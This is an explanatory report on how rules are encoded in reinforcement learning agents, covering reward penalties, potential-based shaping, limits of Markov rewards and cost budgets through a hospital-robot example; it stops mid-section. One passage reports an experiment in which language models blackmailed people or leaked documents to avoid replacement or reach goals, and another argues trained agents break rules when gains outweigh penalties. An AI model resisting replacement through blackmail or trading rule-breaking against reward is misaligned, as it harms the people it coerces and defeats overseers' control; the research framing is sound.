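# How behavioural constraints are encoded in reinforcement learning agents, and why they are hard to inspect

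## What a reinforcement learning agent stores, and where a rule could be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over the long run. Unlike in learning from labelled examples, nobody supplies the correct action for each situation. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

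Operators usually want limits on such an agent as well as results. A *behavioural constraint*, or rule, is a limit on what an agent may do, regardless of what it would gain by exceeding it. For example, a delivery robot must stay out of a closed corridor even if the corridor is a shortcut. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the limit as a condition, and an auditor can search the code for it. A trained agent usually contains no such line of code, so anyone checking for the rule has to start with what the agent does contain.

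### The decision problem

The standard description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$, the set of states the environment can be in;
- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
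- $R(s, a, s')$, the reward for that transition, always a single number;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to $P$: the chances of the next state depend on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Its states are squares on the floor plan, its actions are moves to a neighbouring square, and every move succeeds. Its reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Two routes lead to the ward. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses an area the hospital has closed. The long route takes 8 steps and avoids that area.

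The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, which for the robot is one delivery trip:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return is 10 − 4 = 6 on the short route and 10 − 8 = 2 on the long route. Discounting would shrink rewards that arrive late. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of a final reward of 1, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The robot's task doesn't need discounting to favour speed, since each step already subtracts 1 from the return.

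A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A *value function* estimates the expected return, either from a state, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, or from taking an action in a state, $Q_\pi(s, a)$, which is called the action value. At the pharmacy, setting off along the short route has an action value of 6 and the long route has 2, provided the robot then continues to the ward. A robot that picks the action with the highest value therefore drives through the closed area. Nothing in $S$, $A$, $P$, $R$ or $\gamma$ marks the area as closed, so the robot is not breaking a rule it was given.

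Real robots rarely receive the state itself, so their policies map observations, such as camera images, to actions. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* points out that one image of a door could match many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. If the closed corridor looks like any other corridor, a policy that uses only the current image cannot treat it differently, whatever the reward.

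### Utility and reward

In decision theory, *utility* is a number that ranks whole outcomes, whereas reward is a number for a single step. The two are easy to confuse because the return serves as the utility in reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises its expected return is maximising expected utility, with whole trips as the outcomes.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out the assumptions needed to represent preferences as rewards. It starts with the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concern preferences between gambles. The preferences must cover every pair, contain no cycles, shift smoothly as the odds change, and stay the same when both gambles are diluted with the same third option. Such preferences can always be represented by a utility function, but it may need a separate number for every trajectory,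 or complete sequence of moves. If the past also makes no difference to how future options compare, each transition needs only two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. The plain sum of rewards that most of reinforcement learning uses requires a stronger condition.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to derive a reward from any such utility. The designer sets the reward at each step to the change in utility, $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the new transition. This reward may depend on the entire history, whereas the ordinary reward $R(s, a, s')$ depends only on the latest transition.

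The scale of these numbers is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the robot's rewards by ten changes the returns to 60 and 20 but leaves the best route the same. A reader therefore can't tell how strict a rule is from a figure of −5 in a reward function without comparing it with the other figures.

Bowling and colleagues also separate the case in which the agent holds the preferences from the case in which a designer holds them and the agent does the maximising. The hospital is an example of the second case. Its managers prefer an 8-step delivery that avoids the closed area to a 4-step delivery that crosses it. The robot's return is 2 for the longer trip and 6 for the shorter one, the reverse of the managers' ranking, and so far the rule exists only in that ranking.

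### What training leaves in the robot

Training turns rewards into behaviour by many small corrections. Q-learning, a method that learns action values, starts from an arbitrary estimate $Q(s, a)$ for each action in each state. After every step it moves one estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

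Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.5. When the robot first rolls from the last square into the ward, it receives 10 − 1 = 9, and the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 4.5. The next time it rises to 6.75, then to 7.875, approaching 9. Estimates for earlier squares take longer to settle, because each is updated using the estimate one square further on. The robot has to try both routes for this to work, so during training it occasionally takes a random action.

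Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$. Each update moves them in the direction that increases the expected return $J(\theta)$, using the rule $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If a robot starts by choosing each route half the time, its expected return is 4. The short route returns 2 more than this and the long route 2 less, so the update makes the short route more likely and the long route less likely. In both procedures, the reward $r$ is the only information the robot receives about what the designer wants.

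After enough trips, a robot trained by Q-learning holds the following, leaving aside moves that turn back:

| Position | Move | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | onto the short route | 6 |
| Pharmacy | onto the long route | 2 |
| Short route, after 1, 2 and 3 steps | onward | 7, 8, 9 |
| Long route, after 1 to 7 steps | onward | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

The robot has stored only these twelve numbers. Each equals 10 minus the number of steps left to the ward. The value 8 appears twice, once on each route, two steps from the ward. The table contains no sentence about the closed area, and nobody could work out from the numbers which squares the hospital has closed.

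A table is practical for twelve numbers, but if the hospital has thirty doors that can each be open or shut, the number of states grows by a factor of $2^{30}$, a little over a billion. Engineers then replace the table with a neural network, which is a function with adjustable weights that takes in the state or the camera image and outputs action values or action probabilities. Each entry in a table belongs to one square and one move, so a person with a floor plan can look up the entries for the closed area and change one without affecting the rest. In a network, no weight is labelled "closed area", and each weight contributes to the outputs for many squares, so a correction made after a trip down one corridor also shifts the outputs for other corridors.

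The functions an agent stores depend on the method. According to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, Q-learning learns $Q$, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learns $\pi$. PPO, a later policy-gradient method, learns $\pi$ and an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Model-based methods are a partial exception to the claim that nothing of the reward survives in the agent, because they also learn the transition probabilities and the reward function, and plan with both. A model-based robot could therefore hold an estimate that entering a certain square carries a penalty. The estimate would still be a number among learned parameters, with no record of why the penalty exists.

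### Three places for the rule

The rule about the closed area could be in the reward, in the learned parameters, or in a separate component that runs alongside the policy.

Most practitioners begin with the reward. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue that standard reinforcement learning has no practical way to specify forbidden behaviours, so engineers adjust the reward by hand until the agent behaves as intended. One of their test tasks includes a requirement much like the hospital's: reach a goal and keep off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. A designer can write this as a weighted penalty in the reward or as a separate cost with a threshold, and a person can read either one in the training code. But the deployed robot normally carries its parameters and not the reward code, so editing that code has no effect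 on the robot until it is retrained.

If the training did what the designer wanted, the robot now takes the long route, and the rule is present in some form in the learned parameters. In the table, it amounts to a relation between two entries, with the short route's value at the pharmacy now below the long route's value of 2. If the short route's value has dropped to 1, the cause could be a penalty of 5 for crossing the closed area or a sticking door that adds five steps. The entry is the same in both cases, although one robot is avoiding a forbidden area and the other is avoiding a delay. If someone repairs the door and training continues, the robot that was avoiding a delay will go back to the short route.

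In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe the same gap from the perspective of ethics, noting that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond "it maximized the reward". They look for the moral status of its behaviour in five parts of the set-up: states, actions, reward signals, learning algorithms and policies. Actions are on this list, so a rule could be encoded by removing the forbidden move from the set of actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formal model, where some actions are illegal in some states, also allows for this. In a real building, though, nothing about the floor stops the robot from rolling onto it, so a separate software component has to withhold the move.

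*Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey, collects examples of such components. Several research groups write safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements that use terms such as "never" and "until", and build an automaton from them that monitors whether the agent follows the rules. One design is called a "restraining bolt". A much simpler device would be enough for the hospital robot. It would hold a list of closed squares and check each move against it. Engineers call this kind of outside block a shield.

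The list of squares is an *explicit constraint*, a rule stored in a form that people can read, edit and check separately from the agent's learned parameters. Staff can compare the list with the floor plan and delete a square when the area reopens. An *implicit constraint* is a regularity in behaviour that results from reward and training and is not written down anywhere in the agent. For example, a robot with no list might take the long route on every trip because a penalty during training lowered the value of the short one.

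The same rule can be explicit in one place and implicit in another. A penalty is a readable line in the training program, but the trained robot has at best an implicit version of the rule, and may have none if the penalty was too small to change its choice of route.

Some researchers use "implicit" to describe how a rule reaches the agent. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) applies the word to safety limits that hold for every task but that the person assigning the task does not spell out. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), implicit constraints are ones that nobody can give the agent directly, so it has to infer them from an expert's behaviour. In this report, "explicit" and "implicit" describe how the agent stores the rule afterwards. A rule can therefore be entirely implicit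 in the robot even if the hospital has put up a sign on the door of the closed area.

Roy and colleagues divide an engineer's ordinary work into four steps: describe the behaviour, write a reward function whose best policy shows that behaviour, train the agent, and evaluate the result. A rule that ends up in learned parameters needs more steps. Someone has to state the rule in a form that training can use, train the agent, and then predict what it will do in situations it did not encounter in training, inspect its parameters for signs of the rule, and test its behaviour. Where a violation would do serious harm, someone also has to prove that the rule holds or enforce it from outside the policy.

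## Setting a penalty for breaking the rule

The most direct way to put the hospital's rule into training is to subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward each time the robot enters the closed area. The rewards for deliveries and steps stay the same, so the designer has only one number to choose. To choose it well, the designer must know a good deal about the building, because the penalty that works depends on what the robot would gain by breaking the rule.

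### The smallest penalty that works

A trip along the short route now returns $6 - p$, and a trip along the long route still returns 2. The robot prefers the long route when $6 - p < 2$, that is, when

$$p > 4.$$

The two routes tie at exactly $p = 4$ because the long route takes four extra steps. The delivery reward of 10 doesn't affect this threshold, since the robot collects it on either route. If the designer sets $p = 3$, the fully trained robot still crosses the closed area on every trip and incurs the penalty each time.

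This assumes that every entry leads to a charge. Suppose the charge depends on a door sensor that registers only a quarter of entries. The average charge for an entry is then $p/4$, and the robot complies only if $p$ exceeds 16. In general, for a gain $g$ and a registered fraction $q$, the penalty must exceed $g/q$. (A robot that could see whether the sensor was working might learn to keep the rule only then, which is a problem for testing.)

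The threshold also depends on other parts of the reward. If each step costs $c$ instead of 1, the short route returns $10 - 4c - p$ and the long route returns $10 - 8c$, so $p$ has to exceed $4c$. At $c = 1$ the threshold is 4, and a penalty of 10 is more than enough. If the managers then raise $c$ to 3 to get faster deliveries, the threshold rises to 12. The robot starts crossing the closed area again, because the short route now returns −12 and the long route −14. The person who edited the step cost may not have known that this would raise the penalty needed to enforce the rule.

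### A third route

The example can also include a 5-step route along the edge of the closed area. The floor there is uneven, and on 10% of trips the robot slips into the closed area and rolls out again without losing time. With $c = 1$ and a working sensor, this edge route returns $5 - 0.1p$ on average. It beats the short route when $p$ is above about 1.1 and the long route when $p$ is below 30.

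| Penalty | Best route | Average return | Entries per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.1 | short | $6 - p$ | 100 |
| 1.1 to 30 | edge | $5 - 0.1p$ | 10 |
| above 30 | long | 2 | 0 |

The penalty needed for full compliance has risen from 4 to 30, although the original two routes are unchanged. The edge route is three steps shorter than the long one and incurs only a tenth of the penalty on average, so the threshold is $3/0.1$. Rarer violations need a larger penalty to deter them, so if the robot slipped on 1% of trips, the threshold would be 300.

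Between the thresholds, changing the penalty doesn't change the best route. A robot trained to the optimum behaves identically at $p = 2$ and $p = 29$, so an engineer who raises the penalty from 2 to 20 sees no improvement and may conclude that penalties don't work here. Short tests can also make a penalty look more effective than it is. With $p = 5$, the robot has about a 35% chance of completing ten test trips without a single entry.

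Each new value of $p$ also requires another computationally intensive round of training. Roy and colleagues point out that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks, are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so a correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. If the robot enters the closed area, the cause could therefore be either the penalty or the training.

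### A large penalty with no effect

Suppose a programmer subtracts 10 when the robot enters the closed area and adds 10 when it leaves, perhaps to encourage it to get out quickly. If the squares reached after the second and third steps of the short route are closed, the four rewards on that route become −1, −11, −1 and 19. They still add up to 6, so the robot still takes the shortcut.

This is an instance of potential-based shaping, which engineers normally use to speed up learning by adding hints to the reward. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

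$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each transition. In the example, $\Phi$ is −10 on closed squares and 0 everywhere else. Over a trip of $T$ steps, each potential that one transition adds is subtracted by the next, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero in states where an episode ends. Otherwise a robot whose trip ended on a closed square would never get its 10 back. With that condition, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every route. According to a lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), shaping likewise shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting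 state.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, potential-based terms are the only additions that guarantee this without assumptions about the environment's transitions or rewards, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. A penalty meant to enforce a rule has to change which policy is best, so it cannot be potential-based. A penalty that isn't potential-based can still fail to enforce the rule, as a plain penalty of 3 does.

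The shaped reward does change the numbers in the robot's table. Optimal action values fall by $\Phi(s)$, which is $-10$ on the closed squares, so the values there rise from 8 and 9 to 18 and 19. The values at the pharmacy are still 6 and 2. The table's highest values in the building are therefore inside the closed area, even though the training code gives a penalty of 10 for entering it.

The theorem covers optimal policies, which a partly trained robot may not have learned yet. If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first trip along the short route sets the estimate for the move into the closed area to −5.5, half of −11. The refund does not yet affect that estimate. A robot tested at this stage could avoid the closed area, then return to it after more training.

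### Rules as prices

So far, the robot has kept the rule only when the charge outweighed the gain. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward-based training can never give an agent a rule of any other kind. They are writing about language models, but their argument begins with two premises that are easy to apply to the robot:

- P1: training shapes a policy through a single channel. It makes policies more likely the more reward they earn, and it assigns reward only to behaviour that it scores.
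- P2: a reward can instil a norm only as a cost for violating it, which they call a price. It cannot remove an action from the options that the agent weighs.

Their first conclusion, C1, is that an agent trained this way breaks the rule wherever the gain from doing so exceeds the price.

They contrast this with an ordinary norm of confidentiality, such as one that forbids an agent negotiating a deal by email from disclosing what is in its principal's private messages. The norm covers every form of disclosure, including paraphrases nobody has thought of. Under it, the prospect of closing the deal is no reason at all to disclose, though another norm might still override it, for instance if a message revealed a threat to someone's life. A reward has none of this structure, only a penalty for disclosure measured in the same units as the value of the deal.

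*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, concentrated on violations that nobody notices. C1 is a separate problem, because a large enough gain outweighs a penalty even if every violation is certain to be noticed and penalised.

Baum and colleagues argue that P1 holds even though developers now give language models their rules in writing, because the text is an input and training on scored behaviour determines what the model does with it. They exempt supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, from P2 because imitation does not penalise violations. Their argument therefore applies only to the reward-based part of a model's training.

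As evidence for C1, Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who placed sixteen leading language models in simulated companies where a model could reach its goal or avoid replacement only by blackmailing someone or leaking documents. Models from every developer did so at least occasionally, and two models blackmailed in 96% of runs. The models acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Explicit instructions against these behaviours reduced them but didn't eliminate them. This fits the idea of a rule that a larger gain outweighs, but it doesn't establish how the models represented the rule. The developer of one of the models later traced the motive mainly to stories in the pretraining text about AI systems preserving themselves. Later models from that developer reportedly score zero on the same test, after training on documents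 about its principles and on fiction about ethical AI.

P2 makes a claim about rewards and a claim about agents. The first is hard to dispute, since a finite penalty is by construction an amount subtracted from the return. The second is that the trained policy weighs gains against that penalty. A robot that looks up action values and picks the highest compares numbers, but a policy network could have learned to turn left at the pharmacy without comparing anything. Baum and colleagues accept this, saying that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a network and that their claim is about what the training objective encodes and selects for. C1 is then a prediction about agents that weigh options, and it leaves open how many trained agents do so.

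### When a finite penalty is enough

A larger gain can outbid the price only if a larger gain is available. Suppose the problem has finitely many states and actions, every trip ends, every violation has some chance of being charged, and at least one policy never breaks the rule. Let $J^*$ be the best expected return among policies that never break it. For a policy $\pi$ that sometimes does, let $J(\pi)$ be its expected return before penalties and $K(\pi)$ the expected number of charged violations per trip. This policy does worse than the best compliant one when $J(\pi) - pK(\pi) < J^*$, or

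$$p > \frac{J(\pi) - J^*}{K(\pi)}.$$

It is enough to check policies that always take the same action in the same state, because randomising between actions cannot beat the best of them. A finite problem has finitely many such policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite. Any penalty above it makes every optimal policy compliant. For the robot, the ratios are $4/1$ for the short route and $3/0.1$ for the edge route, so the largest is again 30.

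Within such a problem, the best behaviour is the same whether engineers penalise breaking the rule or make it impossible. Take one robot trained with $p = 40$ and another from which engineers have removed the moves onto the short and edge routes. Both take the long route on every trip. Their behaviour differs if the hospital doubles the reward deducted for each step and resumes training. The edge route then returns −4 to the first robot and the long route −6, so the first robot switches to the edge route. The second stays on the long route because it has no move onto the edge route.

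Several published results give finite thresholds under different assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) restates a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. If some policy is best at avoiding violations from every state, there is a finite weight on violations for which every optimal policy is also best at avoiding them. Neufeld also proves that the size of the punishment does not matter. The two results are compatible because violations have their own value function, which the agent either multiplies by a weight or ranks above the task. Halving the punishment halves that value function, and doubling the weight cancels the change. The threshold therefore applies to the weight instead of the punishment, and only a strict ranking removes it.

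The threshold is higher when the penalty arrives long after the mistake that led to it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study machines that can pass a point of no return well before they fail, as a robot would on a ramp too steep to brake on. They prove that a finite penalty is enough if rewards are bounded, moves have predictable results, and failure follows within a fixed time $T_f$ of the point of no return. The agent discounts a penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps later, so the threshold contains a factor of $1/\gamma^{T_f}$. A short-sighted agent may therefore need a much larger penalty for the same rule. For a delay of 50 steps, the factor is about 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 194 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

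*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses similar reasoning for failures that are permanent and cost $C$ at every step afterwards. It compares the most an agent could collect before failing within $H$ steps with the least it could collect by staying safe forever. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, that comparison gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

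The designer can calculate the penalty without solving the whole problem, but must know the range of rewards and the time to failure in advance.

Chance makes the calculation harder. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) considers unsafe states that end the episode. Its formula multiplies the range of rewards by the longest expected episode, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The penalty is larger when the agent has less control. The result can be far too high, so it is better read as a safe upper estimate, although *ROSARL* presents it as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose that entering the closed area ended the hospital robot's trip, and that slips happened on the third step of the edge route. Rewards run from −1 to 9, the longest trip takes 8 steps, and the two closest routes differ by 0.1 in their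 chance of ending safely. The formula gives $10 \times 8 / 0.1 = 800$, but any penalty above 23 makes the long route best.

These results all describe optimal policies, but training may not reach one. Neufeld trained agents with and without a rule against eating ghosts, on a miniature Pac-Man game where eating the only ghost earned 200 points. After 9,000 training games, an agent without the rule ate 0.851 ghosts per game. Agents trained with the rule, by weighting or by ranking, ate 0.142, so they still broke it in roughly one game in seven even though a suitable penalty existed for this game. Adding a separate program that filtered out forbidden moves reduced the figure to 0.001, so nearly all of these violations were avoidable.

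Some methods also reward the policy for keeping its choices partly random, which helps it explore. Such a policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty removes violations entirely. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for this case: for any tolerated level of risk, a large enough penalty keeps the optimal policy within that level. With the original two routes and one common form of randomisation, the robot takes the short route with probability $1/(1 + e^{(p-4)/\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. At $\alpha = 1$ and $p = 10$, it takes the short route on about one trip in 400.

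### When the gains are unknown or unlimited

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, offers a counterexample to finite penalties. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action pays $G$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks the rule and incurs a penalty $M$. Its expected reward is $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M$, which is positive whenever

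$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{G + M}.$$

For any finite $M$, Besanson picks an $\varepsilon$ below this limit, and the best policy then breaks the rule.

The counterexample depends on choosing $\varepsilon$ after $M$. With $G = 3$ and $M = 100$, it works only if the violation probability is below about 2.9%. A designer who already knows that the probability is 10% can make the safe action best by choosing any $M$ above 27. The counterexample therefore shows that no single penalty works in every environment, but the proposition it is meant to support is the stronger claim that in some environments no finite penalty works at all. Besanson does note that the example isn't meant to show that a reward function can never represent a constraint, and that it illustrates a recurring pattern rather than a general theorem.

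The stronger proposition, that no finite penalty eliminates violations, is true if the agent has a continuous range of choices. Suppose the robot can choose how close to the closed area it drives, and so can select any probability $\varepsilon$ of slipping in. Suppose also that accepting this probability saves $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps compared with the safest line. With a penalty of $p$ for slipping in, the net gain is $\sqrt{\varepsilon} - p\varepsilon$, which is largest at $\varepsilon = 1/(4p^2)$ and positive there for every finite $p$. The best policy slips on one trip in 400 with a penalty of 10, and on one in 40,000 with a penalty of 100. Violations become very rare but never reach zero, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is in the closed area.

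A more practical difficulty is that the designer may not know the stakes when setting the penalty. Suppose each delivery has an urgency label that sets the step cost $c$, and the robot can read the label. Training covers $c = 1$ and $c = 2$ with $p = 70$. The edge route makes the threshold $30c$, so this penalty is sufficient for both labels. If a delivery then arrives with $c = 3$, the threshold rises to 90, and breaking the rule becomes the better choice under the designer's own reward. If urgency has no upper limit, no finite penalty is sufficient for every label.

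A trained robot no longer has access to the reward code, so the code doesn't determine how it would respond to the new label. The robot might still take the long route, as it did in training, or it might have learned to take more risks on urgent deliveries.

Baum and colleagues base their argument on this difficulty. They grant that trainers can raise the penalty when they see an agent break a rule for a larger reward during training, but trainers cannot set a penalty to match gains that never appear in training. A further premise, P5, is that deployed agents will encounter such gains. For a robot on a fixed floor plan with fixed rewards, P5 is false, and a penalty above 30 ensures that the optimal policy follows the rule. For an agent that handles correspondence and money for many people, nobody can list the possible gains, and P5 is much more plausible. How strongly the argument supports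 C1 for a given agent depends on which of these two it more closely resembles.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also propose an algorithm that sets the penalty during training, using the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. The designer no longer has to guess, but the problem remains because the penalty reflects only the gains the agent has encountered.

### What very large penalties do to learning

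Massiani and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policies. In theory, then, a designer who doesn't know the threshold could choose an enormous penalty. But they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned.

The robot example illustrates the conditioning problem. Two permitted routes that differ by one step differ by 1 in return. If a network must also output values near −1,000,000 for moves into the closed area, an error of one part in a million in those values is as large as that difference. The network can therefore predict the penalty almost perfectly and still choose badly among the permitted routes.

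Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured how the size of the penalty affected learning speed in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. Reaching the goal earned 1, each step cost 0.1, and a random move replaced the agent's own choice a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that entered the lava, and learning took longer to converge with large ones. When they increased the share of random moves, their tuning algorithm settled on larger penalties, as the theory predicts.

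The same group found that larger penalties helped substantially in a harder task, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles. Each collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm using that reward, and two algorithms that treated collisions as a separate cost, all learned fast routes with many collisions. Replacing the −1 with the automatically tuned penalty sharply reduced the collisions. It also lowered the average return, and the paper describes the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

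Risk aversion can stop an agent from doing its job when every way of doing it carries some chance of a violation. Suppose that on one in a thousand trips by the long route, someone bumps the robot into the closed area, and that the robot can refuse a delivery for a return of 0. The long route then returns $2 - 0.001p$ on average. If the penalty $p$ is above 2,000, the best policy is to keep the rule by refusing every delivery and staying in the pharmacy.

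## Rules that no single reward can state, and cost budgets

A penalty can work for the closed area because each violation happens at a single step, on a square the robot can recognise. Other rules concern how choices in different places fit together, what happened earlier, or how often something may happen. For some of these rules, no reward attached to single steps, however large the penalty, makes all the permitted behaviour, and only that, optimal.

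### Rules that leave a choice open

Suppose a robot shuttles between wards A and B and takes either a red or a blue trolley into each. To stop infections spreading, the hospital requires a different trolley in each ward, but it doesn't matter which goes where. If the robot always makes the same choice in the same ward, it has four possible policies. The rule permits RB (red in A, blue in B) and BR, and forbids RR and BB.

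The choice of trolley doesn't affect which ward comes next. The return is therefore a fixed weight $n_A$ times the reward in ward A plus a fixed weight $n_B$ times the reward in ward B. For example, $V(RB) = n_A\, r(A, \text{red}) + n_B\, r(B, \text{blue})$. Writing out all four returns gives

$$V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB),$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. Now suppose the designer makes RB and BR both optimal, with return $M$. The left side is then $2M$. Neither RR nor BB can exceed $M$, so both must equal $M$. Any reward that makes both permitted arrangements optimal makes the forbidden ones optimal too, along with every random mixture of the four.

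The example, without the trolleys, comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind, they prove that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state, action and next state. Some of these tasks still cannot be expressed when the designer may also choose the discount factor.

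Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, so that each policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The requirement that acceptable policies earn higher returns than the others then becomes a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

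The designer could instead require only that every permitted policy score higher than every forbidden one, without requiring the permitted policies to score equally. No reward can meet this weaker requirement for the earlier trolley rule either, because the left side of the equation would have to be larger than the right. A reward can meet it for the rule "use the blue trolley in at most one ward", which permits RR, RB and BR. A small penalty for each use of blue ranks BB last, although RR then scores higher than RB and BR.

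A designer who only wants the robot to comply can still reward red in A and blue in B, which makes RB the single best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward can make any fixed, non-random policy optimal in this way. But this adds a restriction that the hospital never asked for. If the red trolley breaks when the robot is about to enter ward A, BR would still satisfy the hospital, but the reward gives the robot no reason to switch trolleys in ward B.

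Several rewards with thresholds can express some rules that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state example by counting uses of one action and setting a lower and an upper limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted number of blue trips is 0 for RR, about 4.7 for RB, 5.3 for BR and 10 for BB. Requiring a count between 2 and 8 therefore permits RB and BR and forbids RR and BB.

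A robot that tosses a coin at every ward also passes this test, with an expected count of 5, yet it carries the same trolley into consecutive wards half the time. On average, it takes each trolley into each ward exactly as often as a robot that tosses a coin once, on its first day, and then sticks to RB or BR. No limit on average counts can therefore permit one of these robots and forbid the other. Miura's general result is that thresholds can separate permitted from forbidden policies only if no forbidden policy has the same average visits as a mixture of permitted ones.

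### Rules about the past and about what remains possible

If the state records which trolley went into the previous ward, the designer can easily detect when the coin-tossing robot repeats a trolley and subtract a penalty each time. The robot can still choose either trolley for the first ward, but it must alternate after that to avoid the penalty.

Many rules need memory of this kind. Abel and colleagues give the example "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. After the agent has moved, its position doesn't show which direction it moved first. A hospital might also bar a robot that has visited the isolation ward from the kitchen until staff disinfect the robot. If the state is only the robot's position, a clean robot and a contaminated one at the kitchen door are in the same state. Adding a yes-or-no entry for contamination solves this but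 doubles the number of states, and ten such entries would multiply the number by 1,024.

Skalse and Abate identify another kind of rule, which they call modal because it concerns what an agent could do. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can follow this rule without ever returning, as long as it could have returned at every moment.

In a known building, the designer can list all the squares from which the robot can't get back to its charger and penalise entering them. But the list depends on the building. If someone fits a door that locks behind the robot, squares that used to be harmless have to be added. Skalse and Abate prove this in general. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies as the modal rule does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the rule makes no real use of what is possible.

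They consider the list a poor solution because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unmapped environments. The objection is weaker for a hospital with an accurate floor plan, where a program could recompute the list whenever a door changes. The general rule would then be in the program, and the reward would contain only the list for one floor plan. A robot trained before a door changed would have learned from the old list.

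Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for ordinary tasks. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### A limit on expected violations

For some operators, an occasional violation is tolerable. Suppose the hospital accepts 5 entries into the closed area per 100 trips. The usual model for such a rule is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes it as a decision process with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict the policies. In the notation of Roy and colleagues, with one restriction, the problem is

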